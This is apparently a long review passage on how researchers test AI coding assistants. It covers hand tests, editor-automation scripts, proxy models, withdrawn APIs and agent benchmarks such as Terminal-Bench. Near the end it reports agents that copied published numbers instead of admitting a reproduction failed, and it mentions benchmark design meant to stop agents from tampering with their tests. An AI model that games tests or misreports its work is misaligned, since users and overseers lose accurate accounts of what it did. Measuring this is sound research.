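Anyone can test this by applying the second team's queries and hashing rule to the programs that Pearce and colleagues archived, without needing the 2021 Copilot. If the old programs still come out at 38%, the product improved, and if they come out at 27%, the measurement changed. Archiving lets later researchers apply improved methods of judging code to products that no longer exist, which is a better argument for it than the usual one about checking for mistakes.

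### Drift measured by one team

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) provide cleaner evidence of drift in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*, because they ran the same test twice themselves. They used HumanEval, a public set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, small programs that check whether an answer gives the right output, so marking requires no judgement.

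Version 1.7.4421 of Copilot solved 28.7% of the problems and version 1.70.8099 solved 46.3%. The margin of error for a difference between two samples of this size is about ±10 points, so a rise of almost 18 points is unlikely to be luck. But the share of answers that failed every test also rose, from 20.1% to 30.5%, while answers that passed only some tests became much rarer. A developer who wants a finished function would prefer the newer version, but one who is happy to repair a rough draft might not.

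The rise may also overstate how much Copilot improved at ordinary work. HumanEval had been public since 2021, and a model trained on its solutions would score well without being any better at new problems.

The team also tested Amazon's CodeWhisperer twice. Its score rose from 24.4% in November 2022 to 31.1% in January 2023, a change within the margin of error. Amazon did not publish version numbers, so the team could give only the test dates, and readers can't tell whether Amazon updated the product between them. Copilot's version numbers are more useful, but they identify the plugin, not the model on GitHub's server.

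### Choosing a small sample

Yetiştiren and colleagues avoided the problem of selection by using a whole benchmark. They tested Copilot, CodeWhisperer and ChatGPT on three forms of each problem, requesting 1,476 answers by hand. In the standard form, which includes a description of the task, ChatGPT solved 65.2% of the problems, Copilot 46.3% and CodeWhisperer 31.1%. When the products were given only the function's name and parameters, ChatGPT's lead over Copilot shrank to about two points (22.0% against 20.1%). When the description was kept but each function's name was replaced with "foo", all three products scored about four points lower than in the standard form.

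Collecting one answer to each of 164 separate problems is an efficient design. At a rate of 40%, the margin of error is ±7.5 points, almost the same as for 1,689 programs from 89 scenarios when programs from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The drawback is that the problems come from HumanEval, which other people designed to test whether code works. When the researchers scanned the answers for security flaws, they found none, and they attributed this partly to the kind of problems HumanEval contains.

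*An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions* (2022), by Nguyen and Nadi, requested solutions in four languages to problems from LeetCode, a website that offers programming puzzles for practice and checks the answers. According to Majdinasab and colleagues, Copilot did best in Java, with 57% of suggestions correct, and worst in JavaScript, with 27%. Because LeetCode checks the answers, marking is easy and requesting the suggestions is the bottleneck. A fully automated study of the same kind, *GitHub Copilot* (2024), covered 1,760 LeetCode problems.

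Pudari and Ernst (2023), in *From Copilot to Pilot*, tested whether Copilot writes code the way experienced programmers recommend. They used only 50 tasks, but chose them so that a small number would be informative. For Python, they took 25 of the most popular idioms, which are the accepted ways of doing common things, such as building a list in one line rather than with a loop. Popular idioms should appear often in Copilot's training data, so this choice gave Copilot its best chance of doing well. For JavaScript, they took 25 recommendations from Airbnb's style guide, skipping matters of taste such as where to put commas.

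Copilot's first suggestion followed the recommendation in 2 of 25 Python tasks and 3 of 25 JavaScript tasks. The recommended version was among the first ten suggestions in another eight Python tasks and five JavaScript tasks. If Copilot rarely suggests the most popular idioms first, it probably does no better with obscure ones. That conclusion depends less on the exact percentage than on the prompts. Pudari and Ernst wrote one prompt for each task, and they acknowledge that other wording might have produced the idiom.

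The researchers archived all their examples, but it is less clear which version of Copilot produced them. The paper gives the plugin's version as 1.30.6165. Pudari's master's thesis, *AI Supported Software Development* (2022), which has the same tasks and results, gives it as 1.31.6194. The difference may not matter, but someone checking whether Copilot's behavior had drifted would need to know the version.

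Hand testing can also cover far more than 50 tasks when the answers are easy to mark. In *SE Factual Knowledge in Frozen Giant Code Model*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2022) tested whether Copilot could supply the full name of a piece of library code from its short name, for example "java.io.File" from "File". They had earlier tested another model automatically on a much larger dataset. For Copilot, they cut the dataset to 1,440 methods (small units of a program) by repeatedly picking a random package of code and then a random method in it. They kept only methods of fewer than 30 lines, which made up 93% of those available.

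The reduced set still used 4,697 distinct pieces of library code. Huang and colleagues also tried many forms of the prompt by hand, varying its wording and the number and order of solved examples. Security researchers would find this scale harder to match because they would also have to judge the answers, whereas Huang and colleagues only had to compare each name with the correct one.

Testing Copilot by hand did not show researchers which model they were testing. Huang and colleagues describe it as a model with 175 billion parameters, while Pudari and Ernst put it at about 13 billion, close to the 12 billion that Thakkar inferred from the plugin.

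### Why researchers worked by hand

None of these papers says that contracts forced researchers to test by hand. Pearce and colleagues come closest with the phrase "restricted usage patterns", which could refer to terms of use. But when they explain the limits of their sample, they mention only the manual interface and the rate limits. It is also hard to find a paper on TabNine that gives its terms as the reason for manual testing.

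Huang and colleagues say they tested Copilot by hand because it "can only be manually invoked". Yetiştiren and colleagues refer to the "dynamic characteristic of code generation tools" in their interactions with programmers, which seems to mean that programmers are meant to respond to the tools' suggestions. Pudari and Ernst don't explain why they worked by hand, but they had only 50 tasks, few enough that the choice needs little explanation.

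*Code Review Automation* (2024) studied tools that comment on code and revise it. The researchers typed their prompts into ChatGPT's web page and limited themselves to 250 cases "due to the high cost of running such an evaluation". They also had to read every answer, because a correct answer from ChatGPT could be worded differently from the reference answer.

Contracts may still have had an unrecorded influence. During the preview, researchers needed GitHub's permission to use Copilot. Pudari thanks the company for access and writes that the research would have been impossible without it. Researchers who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid unusual uses of its product, even if the terms allow them. A university's lawyers could also have advised against using a script without the paper mentioning it.

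As a statement about technology, though, "can only be manually invoked" was too strong. *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* (2023), which appeared two months after Huang and colleagues' paper, described a test on 892 methods in which a script triggered Copilot. *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation* (2024) gave the lack of a programming interface as the reason for building a tool that operated the editor automatically.

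## Tests that operate the editor by script

A script can open a file in the editor, move the cursor, press the keys that request a completion and save whatever appears. This method, called interface automation, needs no help from the vendor. It tests the whole product, because the plugin receives the same keystrokes it would get from a person, and it makes much larger samples practical than testing by hand. But if the editor freezes or a window pops up, the script may record the result as if Copilot had produced it, whereas a person would notice the problem.

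### Two scripts for Copilot

Antonio Mastropaolo and colleagues built such a script for *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques* to test whether Copilot writes the same code when developers describe the same task in different words. From 1,401 open-source Java projects, they selected 892 methods that had a written description and tests covering at least 75% of their statements. They deleted the body of each method and prepared up to four versions of its description: the original sentence, a paraphrase by one of the researchers, a paraphrase by a language model, and a translation into French and back. They read the machine paraphrases and analysed only those that kept the original meaning.

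The team wrote the script in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs on a Mac. It opened each file in VS Code, put the cursor between the method's braces, pressed return, waited up to 20 seconds and stored the suggestion. It tried each description both with the whole file in place and with only the code before the method, which meant up to 6,934 requests. Copilot sometimes wrote several methods instead of one, so the researchers needed another program to extract the first valid method from each reply. They limited the study to Java partly because of the work these tools required.

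With the whole file in place, the researchers' own paraphrases changed Copilot's code for 408 of the 892 methods, or 46%. In those cases, about 30% of the code's tokens typically differed. The overall score changed little, so a benchmark that reports only totals would have missed most of this instability. Copilot passed the tests for 112 methods with the original descriptions and 122 with the paraphrases, but only 98 with both.

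The 46% may include random variation between answers. Mastropaolo and colleagues did not report sending the original descriptions twice to measure this variation. Doing so would have taken another 892 requests, or at most five hours of running the script.

Ionut Daniel Fagadau and colleagues used a script on a much larger scale in *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation*. They took 100 methods from the collection Mastropaolo's team had built and 100 programming puzzles from LeetCode, then varied eight features of the prompt, three of style and five of content, in every possible combination. Each short GitHub description allowed 96 versions and each longer LeetCode description allowed 1,152, for a total of 124,800 prompts.

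Their tool used PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. It opened VS Code on the right file, searched for the empty method, moved the cursor into it and called Copilot with keyboard shortcuts. It then took screenshots until a suggestion appeared, accepted it, saved the file and closed the editor.

Examples of input and output made the clearest difference. When a LeetCode prompt included them, Copilot's code was significantly more likely to compile and to pass the tests (p = 0.0001 for both). A summary of the method's purpose also helped code pass the tests, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.04). The present tense may have worked slightly better than the future tense in the GitHub prompts (p = 0.1). Neither describing the limits on the inputs nor mentioning boundary cases, such as an empty list, significantly affected correctness. Mentioning boundary cases did make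 the code for GitHub methods longer and less like the developers' own code.

With this many answers, even trivial effects can be statistically significant. On a scale from 0 (identical code) to 1, the code for LeetCode prompts had an average distance from the reference solution of 0.601 when the prompt was in the active voice and 0.599 when it was in the passive. That difference was statistically significant but too small for any developer to notice.

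It is also unclear how far the result about examples applies outside LeetCode. Fagadau and colleagues did not add examples to the GitHub prompts because they did not want to introduce bias by writing them themselves. LeetCode's puzzles and many of their solutions are public, so the examples might have helped Copilot recognise a puzzle from its training data rather than understand the task.

The two studies' scores are similar, which suggests that both scripts worked reasonably well. Copilot passed all the tests for about 13% of methods in the first study and 17% of the GitHub prompts in the second. These prompts came from only 100 methods, so chance could easily explain the difference.

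### How long a script takes

If every request took the full 20 seconds, the first study's 6,934 requests would take about 39 hours. At an assumed 10 seconds each, the second study's 124,800 prompts would take about 14 days. A person working 40 hours a week would need 26 weeks to get through those same prompts at 30 seconds each.

Two weeks is practical for a research team but slow for an automated test, because the script has to open windows and wait for the screen to change. It also usually can't share the keyboard and mouse with anyone else. A team could run several editors at once on separate machines, but rate limits and the terms' restrictions on extra accounts reduce the time this would save.

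The long run also makes mistakes slow to correct. A team that finds an error in its prompts after 14 days must decide whether to repeat the whole run. A trial run with a few hundred prompts, checked by eye, is therefore worth the extra day.

### Testing for consistency and for leaked secrets

In *CCTEST*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether small changes to a program lead to very different completions. They took 2,910 Python functions and used the first half of each as a prompt. They then created up to nine variants of each prompt, for example by renaming a variable, adding a line that prints a value or inserting code that never runs. They gave the resulting 22,808 prompts to Copilot and seven freely available models.

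The researchers compared the completions within each family of prompts and flagged any that differed unusually from the others. On their strictest setting, they flagged 10.9% of Copilot's completions and 16.5% to 22.1% of those from each of the other models. Copilot also had the fewest flagged completions on the four looser settings. Two of the researchers checked 800 flagged completions from all eight systems and agreed that 689 (86%) were real outliers.

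The comparison may even understate Copilot's consistency. The team ran the other models on its own server and turned off random sampling, so the same prompt should always have produced the same answer. It could not do either with Copilot. Consistent code can still be wrong, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the completions worked.

Copilot also failed to return any output more often than the other systems. It accounted for 41 of the 58 prompts for which the eight systems returned nothing, though that was only 0.18% of its prompts. The team suspected that Copilot withholds an answer when its model can't produce valid code or has little confidence in it. The plugin's filters are another possible cause, since the seven bare models had none.

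A fault in the testing setup could also have caused the empty replies. Readers can't rule this out because neither the paper nor the project's website, *cctest info*, explains how the prompts reached Copilot. The researchers mention only that they bought the standard single-user licence. Requesting 22,808 completions by hand would take 190 hours at 30 seconds each, so the team probably used a script, which may have operated the editor or communicated with the plugin more directly.

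*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) gives much more detail. The researchers tested whether coding assistants reproduce passwords and access keys that their models memorised from public code. Citing "restricted usage", they used KeyMouseGo, which records and replays mouse and keyboard actions. They ran 900 prompts, opened each file in a blank project and read up to ten suggestions for each. They also reported the plugin versions and run dates.

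The script left 30 seconds between requests, which the researchers described as an ethical precaution. At that pace, 900 prompts take seven and a half hours. A small, slow test is better suited to this question than to a comparison of prompt styles, because even one working password in the output would show that the problem exists.

| Study | Prompts sent to the product | Timing | Suggestions read | Separation between prompts |
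|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastropaolo and colleagues | Up to 6,934 | Up to 20 seconds for a reply | First | Not described |
| Fagadau and colleagues | 124,800 | Until a reply appeared | One | Editor closed each time |
| Li and colleagues | 22,808 | Not described | First | Not described |
| *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* | 900 | 30 seconds between requests | Up to ten | Blank project each time |

### What can go wrong

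When a script waits 20 seconds and nothing appears on the screen, the result doesn't show why. The cause may be inside the product, such as a filter or a request that the plugin never sent, or outside it, such as a rate limit on the account or a failed internet connection. A researcher who records all of these as refusals will misjudge the product.

In Mastropaolo's study, missing suggestions could have distorted the result only slightly. Copilot gave no suggestion for about 30 of the 892 methods. Even if it should have returned correct code for all of them, the share of methods that passed would have risen only from 13% to 16%. The risk is greater in studies of rare events. If a researcher measures how often Copilot refuses a certain kind of request, a few dozen timeouts counted as refusals could account for the whole result.

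Three quarters of the methods in the study by Fagadau and colleagues did not compile, and the study has no separate category for empty replies. A Java method that should return a value does not compile if its body is empty, so any suggestion the script missed could have been counted among these failures. The same could happen if the script accepted a partly complete suggestion.

The published averages give some reason to check whether missed suggestions caused some of the failures. For the LeetCode prompts, methods that did not compile averaged about 6 lines, compared with about 17 for those that did. The researchers took this as a sign that wrong code is often too simple. For the GitHub prompts, the averages were much closer, at 9.5 and 11.2 lines, so missed suggestions are unlikely to explain most of the failures there. The team published its prompts and responses, so anyone can count how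 many methods are empty or stop in the middle of a statement.

A tester can reduce this problem by repeating every request that returns nothing and sending a simple control prompt about every hundred requests. If the control prompt also returns nothing, the fault probably lies with the connection, the account or the script. The plugin's own log may also show whether a request left the computer.

Other open files can also affect the result, because the plugin adds snippets from similar ones to the prompt. If a script leaves its earlier files open, the most similar one will often be another version of the same task, perhaps with Copilot's previous answer in it. Copilot could then copy that answer. In a study of how rewording a task changes the output, this would make Copilot look more consistent than it is.

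Closing the editor after each prompt, as Fagadau's tool did, largely prevents this. Mastropaolo's team does not mention closing its files. The blank projects in the credential study prevent it more fully but are less realistic, since developers rarely work in a project with only one file. A tester who wants realistic conditions can instead open the same set of neighbouring files for every prompt.

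The request filter that Thakkar found in the early plugin is harder to control for, since a script that accepts every suggestion at regular intervals gives the filter an unusual history. Mastropaolo and colleagues note that their script accepted each suggestion whole, whereas a developer might keep only part of it.

The vendor may also update the model during a long run. Suppose a script runs prompts without examples in the first week and prompts with examples in the second, and the vendor installs a better model in between. If that model raises the pass rate from 12% to 16%, the researchers will wrongly credit the examples with the improvement. Running the prompts in random order prevents this, because each model then receives roughly equal numbers of both kinds. Neither of the two large Java studies reports its prompt order.

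Testers can usually stop the editor and plugin from updating themselves, but they can't stop changes on the server. Control prompts can help detect those changes. If Copilot's answers to the same 50 prompts change suddenly on the ninth day, testers can analyse the results from before and after that day separately.

A script that reads only the first suggestion is the right way to measure how helpful Copilot is in ordinary work, but a poor way to find out what it can produce. If each suggestion independently had a 3% chance of containing a real password, a test that read one suggestion per prompt would find a password for 3% of prompts, while a test that read ten would find at least one for 26%.

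### Scripts for agents

Agents make this kind of automation easier because the script can type an instruction into a chat box and let the agent find the files, so it no longer has to place the cursor precisely. They also make it slower, because an agent may work for several minutes. The script then has to detect when the agent has finished.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a security study of Cursor and Copilot's agent mode, used a script that started a new copy of the editor for each test, loaded a project, opened the chat, chose a model and sent the instruction. The script allowed 180 seconds per test and logged the commands the agent ran. The researchers collected 2,826 results on a rented cloud server. This could have taken up to six days if the tests ran one after another. They ran each test only once and acknowledge that the time limit could interrupt a sequence of commands.

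The main tests of Cursor used its "Auto" mode, in which Cursor picks the model. Cursor recommended this configuration, but different tests may have used different models. The researchers also tested two named models in both editors, which makes those results easier to compare.

A script for a terminal program can be much simpler because it can read text instead of interpreting screenshots. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) describes a script of about 15 lines meant to keep a coding agent working on mathematical proofs without supervision. The script saved the contents of the terminal every 60 seconds. If two copies in a row were identical, it typed the standard instruction again and pressed enter. The script was written for using an agent, but an evaluator could use the same technique to test one. It treats an agent that prints nothing for a minute as finished, though the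 agent might still be working.

Judging the results may now limit the size of a study more than collecting them does. Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, had Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf build five kinds of web application. Mariani also worked on the study with 124,800 prompts, but this one covers only 48 projects. A computer can check in seconds whether a short method passes its tests, but the researchers also had to inspect each complete application themselves. They found that the automated tests the agents wrote accounted for 49.6% of all errors.

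Marceca and colleagues set all three products to use the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, so that differences between the results would reflect the software around it. The differences were small. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out during the work, which lasted from April 2025 to January 2026, and the team repeated one of the five tasks with it. But the products had also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the model.

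*Coding with Eyes* (2026) avoided operating the editor by testing Cursor through its command-line version, which a script can start directly. This removes the need for screenshots and cursor movements, but the results may not apply to the editor if the two versions assemble context differently.

### Whether pacing makes a script acceptable

The researchers who wrote these scripts present them mostly as a solution to a technical problem. Mastropaolo and colleagues write that Copilot had no open programming interface and that making thousands of requests by hand was "clearly not an option". Neither they nor Fagadau and colleagues discuss GitHub's terms when describing their scripts or the limits of their studies. Li and colleagues mention their licence but not what it allows. The "restricted usage" in the credential study could refer to either the terms or the missing interface, as could the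 similar phrase that Pearce and colleagues used.

The argument for such scripts is that they do not harm the vendor if they use the service as an ordinary user would. The researcher pays for a subscription, sends one request at a time and stays within the rate limits. At one request every 10 seconds, even the largest of these studies would have sent 8,640 requests a day, a negligible share of Copilot's traffic. The 30-second gap in the credential study reduces the load further.

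The opposing view is that a clause forbidding access by automated means, such as Anysphere's for Cursor, covers slow scripts too, since it makes no exception for them. Vendors also set a flat monthly price on the assumption that people take breaks and sleep. A script that runs day and night can use far more of the service than a person with the same subscription. If a researcher adds random delays to make the script look human, the vendor could reasonably see this as an attempt to avoid detection.

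The cost argument for banning scripts is weak for completions, which are short and cheap, but stronger for agents. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* describes work that began on $20-a-month subscriptions, which ran out of credit so quickly that there was little to automate. A script became necessary only after a move to a $200 plan with much higher limits. Vendors can therefore control their costs through usage limits, without banning scripts.

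Running a script more slowly helps a researcher argue that the activity is not "excessive" under Copilot's terms. A slower script still breaches Cursor's terms, though it puts less load on the servers.

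## Tests through programming interfaces and command-line tools

Scripts that simulate keystrokes are slow and fragile because they work through a screen made for people. A script can avoid the screen by querying the model through its API, but the test then leaves out most of the product. Since 2025, scripts have often been able to run the product itself through an interface that the vendor supports.

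### Testing the model instead of the product

Copilot had no programming interface, but OpenAI offered Codex through one, so many researchers tested Codex as a proxy for Copilot. *Piloting Copilot and Codex* (Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues, 2022) tested both, so its results show how far conclusions about one apply to the other.

The study tested Codex and Copilot on the Python problems in HumanEval and on 300 LeetCode problems in six languages. The researchers queried the code-davinci-002 version of Codex through the API. For Copilot, they logged in once through its extension for the Neovim editor. Their script then sent requests to Copilot's language server, a background program that an editor calls to get completions. On LeetCode, each product had one try at each problem. On HumanEval, Copilot had one try at each problem, but Codex had 100, and its score is the average share of tries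 that succeeded.

| Problems | Solved by Copilot | Solved by Codex at default settings |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| LeetCode, Java | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| LeetCode, C++ | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| LeetCode, C# | 44.3% | 33.7% |
| LeetCode, JavaScript | 37.3% | 32.3% |
| LeetCode, Python | 33.7% | 30.3% |
| LeetCode, C | 18.7% | 18.3% |

Copilot did better than Codex on all seven sets, by 0.4 to 10.6 percentage points. The order of difficulty was almost the same for both, with only Java and C++ switching places. A tester with access to Codex alone would have learned which languages were hardest for Copilot, but would have underestimated how often it succeeded.

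At a lower temperature, Codex's results could have overstated Copilot's performance instead of understating it. Codex's default temperature was 1. When Döderlein and colleagues lowered it to 0.2, Codex solved 38.8% of HumanEval, more than Copilot did. Lowering it to 0 raised Codex's score on the JavaScript problems from 32.3% to 70.3%. The researchers did not know what temperature Copilot used, so they could not tell which setting would make Codex a fair stand-in.

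Changing the prompt sometimes affected Copilot and Codex in the same way. Without the task description, Copilot's HumanEval score fell to 8.5% and Codex's to 7.7%. But adding a standard header line that tells the computer which program should run the file lowered Copilot's score from 31.1% to 17.1% and barely changed Codex's. Adding an author's name lowered Copilot's score by 9 to 13 points and raised Codex's by one or two. Pearce and colleagues, who wanted to know whether author names matter in Copilot, would have got the wrong answer by testing Codex instead.

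These differences arose even though the script gave Copilot only the prompt, the file's name and the programming language. Copilot had no neighbouring files to draw on, and no filter decided whether to send the request, so the differences must come from the model, its settings or GitHub's server. Döderlein and colleagues treated Copilot and Codex as two configurations of one model, but Thakkar had found the name "cushman-ml" in the plugin, not "davinci". They may therefore have compared two models of quite different sizes.

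### What a proxy leaves out

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests the security of code written by 20 models but, despite its title, covers no coding assistants. The researchers reused 54 C and Python scenarios that Pearce and colleagues had written for Copilot, and had each model complete every scenario once. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo wrote safe code in 67% of the scenarios, and two versions of Llama 2 did so in 43%. With 54 programs per model, the margin of error is about ±13 percentage points, so the test separates the best models from the worst but is little help in ranking those in between.

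These figures are not directly comparable with the 56% of Copilot's programs that Pearce and colleagues found safe in the same scenarios. The two teams judged safety differently, so the same coding model could score very differently under each method. Mou and colleagues trained a model to judge safety, and it agreed with human experts on 78% of a sample of these programs. On the same sample, CodeQL, the main tool in Pearce and colleagues' 2021 study, produced a safety rate 34 points above the experts' own.

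Mou and colleagues also describe the 1,084 programs from 2021 as the output of Codex, but Pearce and colleagues collected them from Copilot. The error doesn't affect the scores, but it attributes to the model any effect that Copilot's plugin and server had on those programs.

A test like this also leaves out context assembly, the product's filters, any instructions the vendor adds to the prompt, and the vendor's choice of model. If a product blocks insecure completions, testing its model alone makes the product look worse than it is. Leaving out code from neighbouring files could shift the result either way.

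Some questions are almost impossible to investigate using the commercial product itself. In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) wanted to let programmers find out whether a vendor had trained on their code. They cite a lawsuit over Copilot and illustrate code completion with TabNine, but they tested four models that they could run themselves.

Their method relies on models being better at predicting code they have already seen. The researchers trained imitation models on code they had chosen and recorded how highly each one ranked the correct next token, both in that code and in code it had never seen. They then trained a classifier to distinguish seen code from unseen code. The method requires the model's ranking of possible tokens at every step, but TabNine's plugin showed only five.

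The classifier was right 84% of the time for a small, older kind of network and 73% of the time for CodeGPT. The researchers had difficulty detecting training data with the larger models, CodeGen and StarCoder. Commercial assistants also run large models, so these results give little reason to expect the method to work on Copilot.

### The withdrawal of Codex

Researchers who test a proxy model still depend on a vendor to keep it available. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would close the Codex API that Thursday. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called the three days' notice "a major strategic misstep" (Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*). He also noted that OpenAI had offered Codex as a free beta for over a year.

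AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count probably misses many papers that used the model without naming it in the abstract, though some of the 96 may only have discussed it. The Twitter user jkronand (2023), who was about to publish a tutorial on prompting methods that ran on code-davinci-002, complained that a year of results in that field had become much harder to reproduce. Others replied that anyone who builds on a closed model should expect this.

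*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) had said five months earlier that it was unclear whether free access would last, and included its model outputs with its published code.

OpenAI recommended that users switch from Codex to GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023), OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick told critics that Codex had been a free, limited beta with heavy rate limits from the start. That is a fair point about what OpenAI had promised, but it doesn't help anyone check a published result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the company hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers.

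Researchers had to apply for access through a form. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that it offered access only "for a limited period of time". It also pointed out that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, so moving to GPT-3.5 would only postpone the problem.

OpenAI's announcement that it would withdraw Codex reached one team in the middle of a laboratory study with beginning programmers. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports that losing Codex within a week would have seriously compromised the results. OpenAI eventually postponed the final withdrawal until early 2024. The researchers now advise others to use open models, though they acknowledge that these may perform worse and need expensive hardware.

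Replacing the model can also break other parts of an experiment. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) started with Codex and later used two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. With ten attempts per bug, the March version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version only 72. The newer version had begun to write whole test files instead of single test methods, which the researchers' software could not process. Without looking at the raw output, they might have concluded that the model had become less than half as good at reproducing bugs.

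Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, tested whether published results could still be reproduced. They examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, and five of the 18 could be run. None of the five fully reproduced the published results, although two did so in part.

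One of the five used code-davinci-002 for most of its experiments, including those on the effect of each addition to the prompt, and nobody can repeat these. Another reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. In 15 reruns, Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56%. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so the gap could come from the model or from something else in the setup.

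Withdrawn models hindered five of the 18 studies. Missing files affected six, and software version problems affected six, including two that also had missing files. Better access to old models would therefore have helped only some of these studies.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open models through a commercial host, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. A team with large enough machines can download an open model's weights and run it themselves, but once a closed model is withdrawn, only its outputs remain available for study.

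### Official routes into the products

Vendors began to let scripts run their agents in 2025. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February. In April OpenAI released a command-line agent named Codex, after the model it had withdrawn. Cursor's command-line tool followed in August and Copilot's in September. All four have a headless mode, in which a script supplies an instruction, the agent works without a person approving each step, and the script collects the result.

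GitHub opened two more routes. In February 2025 it published Copilot's language server for makers of other editors, and in January 2026 it released a preview of a development kit for building Copilot's agent into other software. Cursor also has a development kit, and its cloud agents run on the company's computers instead of the tester's. A script sends an agent an instruction and the address of a code repository, then retrieves the changes when the agent has finished.

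Programming interfaces and command-line tools avoid most of the trouble with screenshots and timeouts. A script can typically choose the model, the working folder and the commands the agent may run. With some products it can also set the effort, meaning how much the model reasons before it acts. Afterwards it can save the changed files and a log of the agent's steps, and often the number of tokens used, the cost and the time taken. When something fails, the script usually gets an error message instead of an empty screen, so the tester is less likely to mistake a lost connection for a refusal.

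The tester still doesn't control everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some of these tools hold the model's effort constant or adjust it in ways evaluators can't see or correct. Changes on the vendor's server also remain a problem, and results from the command line may not apply to the editor.

### Benchmarks of whole agents

Terminal-Bench is the best-known benchmark that uses these routes. The Laude Institute hosts it together with Harbor, the project that develops the software that runs the tests. A single Harbor command specifies the benchmark version, the product, the model and the number of attempts, so another team can start the same test by copying the command.

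Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, from August 2026, has 66 tasks in software, science, security and other fields. Harbor starts each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and gives the agent instructions and up to eight hours to work. Harbor then copies the agent's work into a second container, where test programs check it. Version 3.0 introduced this separation to make it harder for agents to tamper with the tests.

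Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard lists the product, model, effort and cost for each result. These are some of the entries:

| Product | Model | Tasks solved | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | $4,700 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | $7,300 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | $3,300 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | $600 |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.3 | 41.8% | $2,700 |

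The percentages fit five attempts at each task, or 330 in all. The cost works out at about $14 per attempt for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. Newer models have since scored slightly higher. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%). But that ranking compares models, so it doesn't show which coding assistant a developer should choose.

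Snorkel AI reports a margin of error of ±3.1 points for Opus 5.5, which covers only the variation between runs. If the 66 tasks are meant to represent terminal work in general, the margin must also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the formula used earlier for hand tests gives about ±9 points. Comparisons between two products are more precise because both are tested on the same tasks.

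Sarkar ranked eight models by how consistently they answered the same prompt, using 22 prompts. To test how stable the ranking was, he redrew the set of prompts at random many times and ranked the models again each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the redrawn sets, but the top two each kept their places in only 68%, which suggests that last place in a ranking from such a small benchmark is more reliable than first place.

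The tests also need correcting. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had changed because they relied on outside software or websites, eight had given the agent too little time or computing power, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. In one, the agent had to write a query for one database system, but the tests required another. The corrections raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, although the product had not changed.

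After such a change, testers can now tell from the version number whether they have to run the agents again. They do if the first number goes up, but if only the second does, they can regrade the work they saved. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated test programs, so testers don't have to pay to run the agents again.

The 22 entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard with a recorded cost add up to about $80,000. Terminal-Bench acknowledges grants for its leaderboard experiments from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, all of which have models on it. The tasks and methods are public, and the grants are not evidence of bias. But a university would struggle to repeat the whole leaderboard without similar support, so in practice outsiders can check a few entries at most.

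The academic study *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind published papers and had them reproduce the results. The researchers removed identifying details and compared studies from before and after the models' training cutoffs, in case the agents had memorised the answers. Claude Code was right on 93.3% of tasks from before the cutoff and 96.2% of those from after it, while Codex was right on 62.9% and 62.5%. Memorisation therefore explains little of the gap between the two agents.

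Some tasks were impossible because of missing code or restricted data, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they didn't have the published paper. When the researchers gave them the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the paper's numbers instead of reporting the failure. The researchers could make this comparison because they controlled which files each agent had.

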